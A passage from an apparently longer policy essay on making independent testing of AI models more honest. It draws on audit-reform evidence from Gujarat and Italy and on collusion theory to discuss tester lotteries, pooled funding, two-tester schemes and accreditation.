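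Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors. They found 56% of readings within the legal limits, but the auditors had reported almost 85%, so about 29% of the auditors' readings were false passes. Under the new rules, this figure fell by 23 percentage points, to about 5%.

Auditors under the old rules tended to report readings just below the limit. For soot and dust from boilers, 73% of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The new rules reduced the auditors' share to 39%, which was still higher than the colleges' 14%.

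Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. The share of readings these firms passed was about 18 percentage points lower at plants under the new rules, where someone other than the plant chose and paid them, than at the other plants. The improvement therefore did not come simply from more honest firms joining the scheme.

### Did the air and water get cleaner?

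The researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants about six months after the last audits and found it was, on average, 0.21 standard deviations lower at those under the new rules. For scale, one standard deviation of a common measure of organic waste was almost seven times the legal limit at plants whose waste water was not treated further after leaving the site. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

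A few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11. The researchers argue that the extreme readings were real, because those plants also had high readings at other times and for other pollutants.

The worst polluters cut their pollution most, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This matches how the board punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was up to one and a half times the limit, and in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. Plants responded to honest reports when those reports could lead to closure. An AI developer that can release its model whatever the tester finds has less reason to respond to an honest report.

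More government inspection had a weaker measured effect. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for one of the project's funders, gives preliminary results from a second experiment, in which retired pollution board staff roughly doubled inspections, from two to four a year. The inspectors found more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers suggest that several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty. Their estimate is too imprecise to show that honest audits work better than extra inspections, but it is a reason not to expect much from extra tests alone.

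### Which of the four changes mattered?

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They do have some evidence about the bonus. The pollution that auditors reported under the new rules fell through the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second, when the bonus began. Something else could have changed at the same time, but there was no similar jump under the old rules.

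The researchers also give reasons to think the parts of the Gujarat reform depend on one another. If a central pool pays but the plant still chooses, an auditor can win work by being lenient. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their readings, they can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. If a lottery assigns the auditor but the fee doesn't cover the work, the auditor will skip measurements. A pooled fund for AI testing that let each developer choose its tester would copy only one part of the reform, so there is no good reason to expect the same result.

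AI testing also differs from measuring smoke in what a repeat check can miss. The colleges could return to the same chimney and measure the smoke again. A second team could similarly rerun a logged test on a stored copy of an AI model and catch a false result, but this would not reveal a dangerous ability that the first tester never looked for. A bonus for accuracy alone would pay testers well for reporting easy tests correctly. A regulator would have to add a reward for new findings or have the second team run some tests of its own.

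Access was less of a problem in Gujarat, because the board could close a plant that refused an audit, a penalty American developers don't face. About three in ten Gujarat plants still filed no report in a given year.

### Italy's lottery for town auditors

Italy made a similar change across much of the country. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, studied the accountants who check town budgets. Mayors used to choose them, but a law of August 2011 replaced that choice with a random draw. Towns switched when their auditor's three-year term ended, between 2012 and 2015, so she could compare towns that had switched with towns that had not yet switched.

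The lottery left few auditors with local ties. The share who lived in the town they audited fell from 31% to under 1%, and the share with the same surname as a local politician fell from 7% to 1%. The share who won a second term fell from 57% to 1%.

Towns then repaid 9% more debt and increased their budget surpluses by 8%, mainly by collecting over 20% more property tax without raising the rates. The auditors also advised the towns, so these figures do not directly measure honest auditing. But the gains were larger where the last auditor chosen by a mayor had been in a first term and could still hope for a second. This is suggestive evidence that the hope of another contract, which leaves no record, had made auditors more lenient.

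These results support Tirole's 1985 inference that organisations keep relationships between supervisors and agents short, because familiarity helps the two to keep a secret bargain. Earlier theory had favoured long relationships, in which people learn more about one another and have less reason to cheat. Where organisations can't keep relationships short, Tirole expected them to fall back on impersonal rules. His example is a foreman who isn't allowed to give a worker a day off, even for a good reason that only the foreman knows.

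Choosing testers by lottery is an extreme impersonal rule. It ignores who would do the job best, but nobody can use the choice to return a favour. Tirole also observed that people high in an organisation often move on sooner than those below them, so a supervisor usually has a longer relationship with the agent than with the principal. AI testing has the same imbalance, since a minister or agency head may leave after two years while a tester may deal with the same developer for ten. A regulator should therefore write its promises to testers into contracts that outlast the officials who made them.

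### A fund that chooses as well as pays

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose a fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would set qualifications for AI testers, pick them and pay them. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of what it invests in general-purpose AI. At the spending levels of the time, this came to between $10 million and $50 million per company, roughly what large American companies pay their auditors.

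Under the formula, a developer's payment depends on how much it invests, not on how many tests it undergoes or what they find, so it cannot save money by discouraging tests. Koivula and Tlaie do not discuss this advantage. But the payment must be compulsory. If seven developers gave equal amounts voluntarily, one could respond to a bad report by threatening to withdraw a seventh of the fund's income. Koivula and Tlaie would ask the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, to start the fund. That may be the quickest way to raise the money, but the law should then fix the contributions and give the Forum no say over testers.

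The fund would not control access. Unless a law or contract required a developer to admit whichever tester the fund picked, the developer could still choose its tester by turning away the strict ones. Koivula and Tlaie want a protected channel through which testers can report interference, and sanctions for developers that retaliate. A duty to admit the fund's choice would be easier to enforce, because a regulator would only need to show that the tester asked for access and the developer refused.

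The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks only for funding that continues after an unwelcome report. A fund could provide this by committing three years' money before the first test. But in Gujarat, auditors may have stayed honest partly because they feared losing well-paid work if the checks exposed them. A tester that kept its money whatever it did would have less to fear, so *f* would fall. The contract should therefore protect the tester from the consequences of an honest finding, but let the fund stop paying if someone other than the developer reviews the logs and finds that the tester hid or invented evidence.

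Koivula and Tlaie draw on the German inspection associations known as TÜV. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association that both inspected boilers and insured them. An inspector that also insures the boiler loses money when it misses a fault, so it has a financial reason to be careful. AI testers cannot insure developers against a catastrophe, but they could perhaps bear a small, capped share of the losses from minor incidents, which would link their income to what happens after release.

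### Accreditation and levels of assurance

A public body could assign testers itself, as the European Commission does for the evaluations it orders. It would need a list of qualified organisations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an accreditation programme run by the testing field, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American board that inspects accounting firms. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and a tester could lose its accreditation. This would raise *f*, since a tester caught hiding a finding would lose its work with every developer.

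Brundage and colleagues also want standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. They call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are among the paper's many authors. They would gain from more demand for audits but would also have to obey these rules.

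Their best-known proposal is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about one system | The peak of current practice, and the recommended minimum |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on company statements, a view of the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
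| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and wider checks than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The scale measures how far an auditor has to trust the developer. Readers also have to trust the auditor, and a higher level does not show that they can. An auditor at AAL-2 sees more than one at AAL-1, so it could withhold more if the developer can reward it. An audit report could state both the assurance level and which of the four decisions the developer controlled. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic would do well on the first, because METR had deep access to staff and internal data, and poorly on the second, because Anthropic issued the invitation and could redact the report.

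Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's directors and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and publishing a shortened or redacted version. If a regulator always received the full text, a developer could protect its trade secrets from rivals without withholding findings from the people who have to act on them.

### Two testers on one model

Sending two testers can deter bribery as well as catch honest mistakes. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, show how a principal can use two supervisors to police each other, even if both would take a bribe. If their reports disagree, the principal rewards the supervisor who has evidence and punishes the other.

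Suppose hiding a finding is worth 100 to a developer. It has to bribe both testers, so it can offer each at most 50. The regulator sets the reward and the punishment at 55 each. The table shows what the testers gain or lose beyond their normal fee.

| | Tester B reports | Tester B hides |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester A reports** | A 0, B 0 | A 55, B −5 |
| **Tester A hides** | A −5, B 55 | A 50, B 50 |

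If B reports, A loses 5 by hiding, so it does better to report. If B hides, A earns 50 by hiding but 55 by reporting. A therefore reports in either case, and so does B, although both would be richer if both hid. The regulator never has to pay the reward, because the reports agree. With one tester and a channel as good as cash, the regulator would have to pay at least 100 for every adverse finding.

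The regulator does pay for the second test, but this would cost far less than rewarding a single tester for adverse findings. METR's work at Anthropic took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or roughly half a person's working year. At $500,000 per person for a full year, a second team of that size would cost about $260,000. If an adverse finding would cost the developer $100 million and one test in five produced one, rewards matching that loss would average $20 million a test.

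Kofman and Lawarrée also ask whether the principal could save money by sending the second supervisor (here, the tester) only sometimes. Heavier punishment alone does not make this work if supervisors always know, or never know, whether they are first. The principal must sometimes tell the second supervisor that they are second, without letting the agent (the developer) know when. A tester who knows that a colleague has already hidden the finding can be sure of the reward for exposing it, and will want a larger bribe to keep quiet than the developer can afford.

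The scheme is weaker in AI testing because Kofman and Lawarrée assume that supervisors always discover the truth, so a disagreement proves that one of them lied. An AI tester may fail to find an ability that another finds. A regulator that punished every disagreement would punish some testers for bad luck, so it should look for findings that appear in a tester's logs but not in its report.

The scheme also fails if the two supervisors can talk to each other, and weakens if they meet repeatedly, because they can then agree to keep quiet. Kofman and Lawarrée assume a large pool of supervisors, but AI testing has a small one. Gujarat checked its auditors using engineering colleges that could not bid for the auditors' work. For AI, a government institute could check a private tester, or a company that tests software security could check a nonprofit.

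### Too few testers

A lottery can work with only five or six testers. With five, each has a one-in-five chance of drawing a given model, whatever it wrote about the previous one. The developer may guess who will come next, but it cannot change the odds. The lottery would have to take account of testers' skills, so that a specialist in biology did not draw a test of hacking ability. It would also have to allow for their size, as in Gujarat, where the researchers gave audit firms work in proportion to their number of certified teams.

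Better terms may also attract more testers. More auditors applied to join the Gujarat scheme than it could use, probably because it paid enough for them to do the work properly. In Italy, almost 14,000 new auditors joined the list after mayors lost the power to choose their auditors. AI testing takes scarcer skills, so the response would be slower. But a new organisation with no contacts at a developer would at least have the same chance of being chosen as an established one.

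New testers know less about the company they examine. In small Italian towns, though, the improvement came mainly where the draw picked one of the new auditors, who had general accounting experience but none with town budgets. Inexperience is still a drawback, since Vannutelli reports in another version of the study's summary that the gains were also larger when auditors had more expertise. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year when an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which fits the overlapping three-year terms proposed earlier for embedded testers.

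### Strangers with access to an unreleased model

Developers will reasonably object to letting an outsider they did not choose examine an unreleased model, since a thief could do great damage with one. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or using AI to summarise records that are too secret to share. A government could also check testers' backgrounds and security before putting them on the list.

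A developer should still be able to object to a particular person, for example one who recently worked for a rival. But letting developers refuse testers without giving reasons would undo much of the reform. If a developer could strike one name in five, every tester would try not to be the strictest. The developer should have to give a security reason to the assigning body, which would draw a replacement at random if it accepted the objection. The body could publish how many objections each developer makes.

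### Who controls the assigning body?

A developer that cannot influence its tester may try to influence whoever picks the tester. Tirole saw this problem with a special police corps that checks the police, and asked, "Who will take care of the caretakers?" Duflo and colleagues warn that the staff who repeated the measurements might have started colluding too if the study had lasted longer than two years.

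Political pressure can also reverse a reform that works. In December 2019 Italy's large towns, while negotiating with the national government over budgets, won back the power to appoint the heads of their audit committees. AI developers are far richer than Italian towns and could press for similar exceptions.

A public lottery gives officials little chance to sell assignments, since anyone can watch the draw. Officials would still decide which testers belong on the list, and developers would lobby hardest over that decision. Written criteria, published reasons for each refusal and a right of appeal would make it easier to check. A lottery also protects developers. Tirole noted that a principal and a supervisor can collude against the agent. If officials chose the tester, a government that disliked one AI company could send it a hostile one.

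### When stopping every deal costs too much

A regulator may do better to let a few side contracts succeed than to make every one unprofitable. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) models a setting in which some auditors are honest, others can be bribed, and nobody can tell them apart. To stop the bribery, the principal has to offer a reward for refusing it, and it has to pay that reward to honest auditors too.

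Suppose one tester in ten would take the developer's money to hide an adverse finding, and the regulator needs a reward of 100 to outbid the developer. For every ten adverse findings, the regulator then pays 1,000 in rewards to get one it would otherwise have missed. It should not pay if a missed finding does damage worth 300, but it should if the finding concerns help with making a pathogen and missing it could do damage worth 50,000.

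Tolerating collusion also weakens deterrence, because a developer that can sometimes buy a tester's silence fears punishment less. Even so, Kofman and Lawarrée find that allowing collusion is always best once the punishment is high enough. A likely reason is that a heavier punishment for the manager also raises the bribe he will offer, and so the cost of preventing bribery, as they point out in an earlier article, *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993). If a developer faced a fine of 1,000 for concealing a danger, and nine testers in ten were honest, it would expect to lose 900 by concealing it. That may be enough to deter it, while the reward needed to outbid its bribes would rise to 1,000.

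This argument depends on most testers being honest, and a regulator cannot be sure they will stay honest if dishonest ones prosper. Khalil and Lawarrée (2006) found that an auditor can be useless if the party it audits can easily compromise its independence, and that even very stiff sanctions for fraud do not then make auditing worthwhile.

Structural remedies make the choice easier by reducing what the developer can offer. In the five-channel example, the regulator had to outbid an offer of 21, so with one dishonest tester in ten it would pay 210 for each finding it saved. If the developer did not control fees and access, it could offer only 13, and the cost would fall to 130. If the regulator also banned the developer from giving testers jobs, the offer would fall to 3 and the cost to 30.
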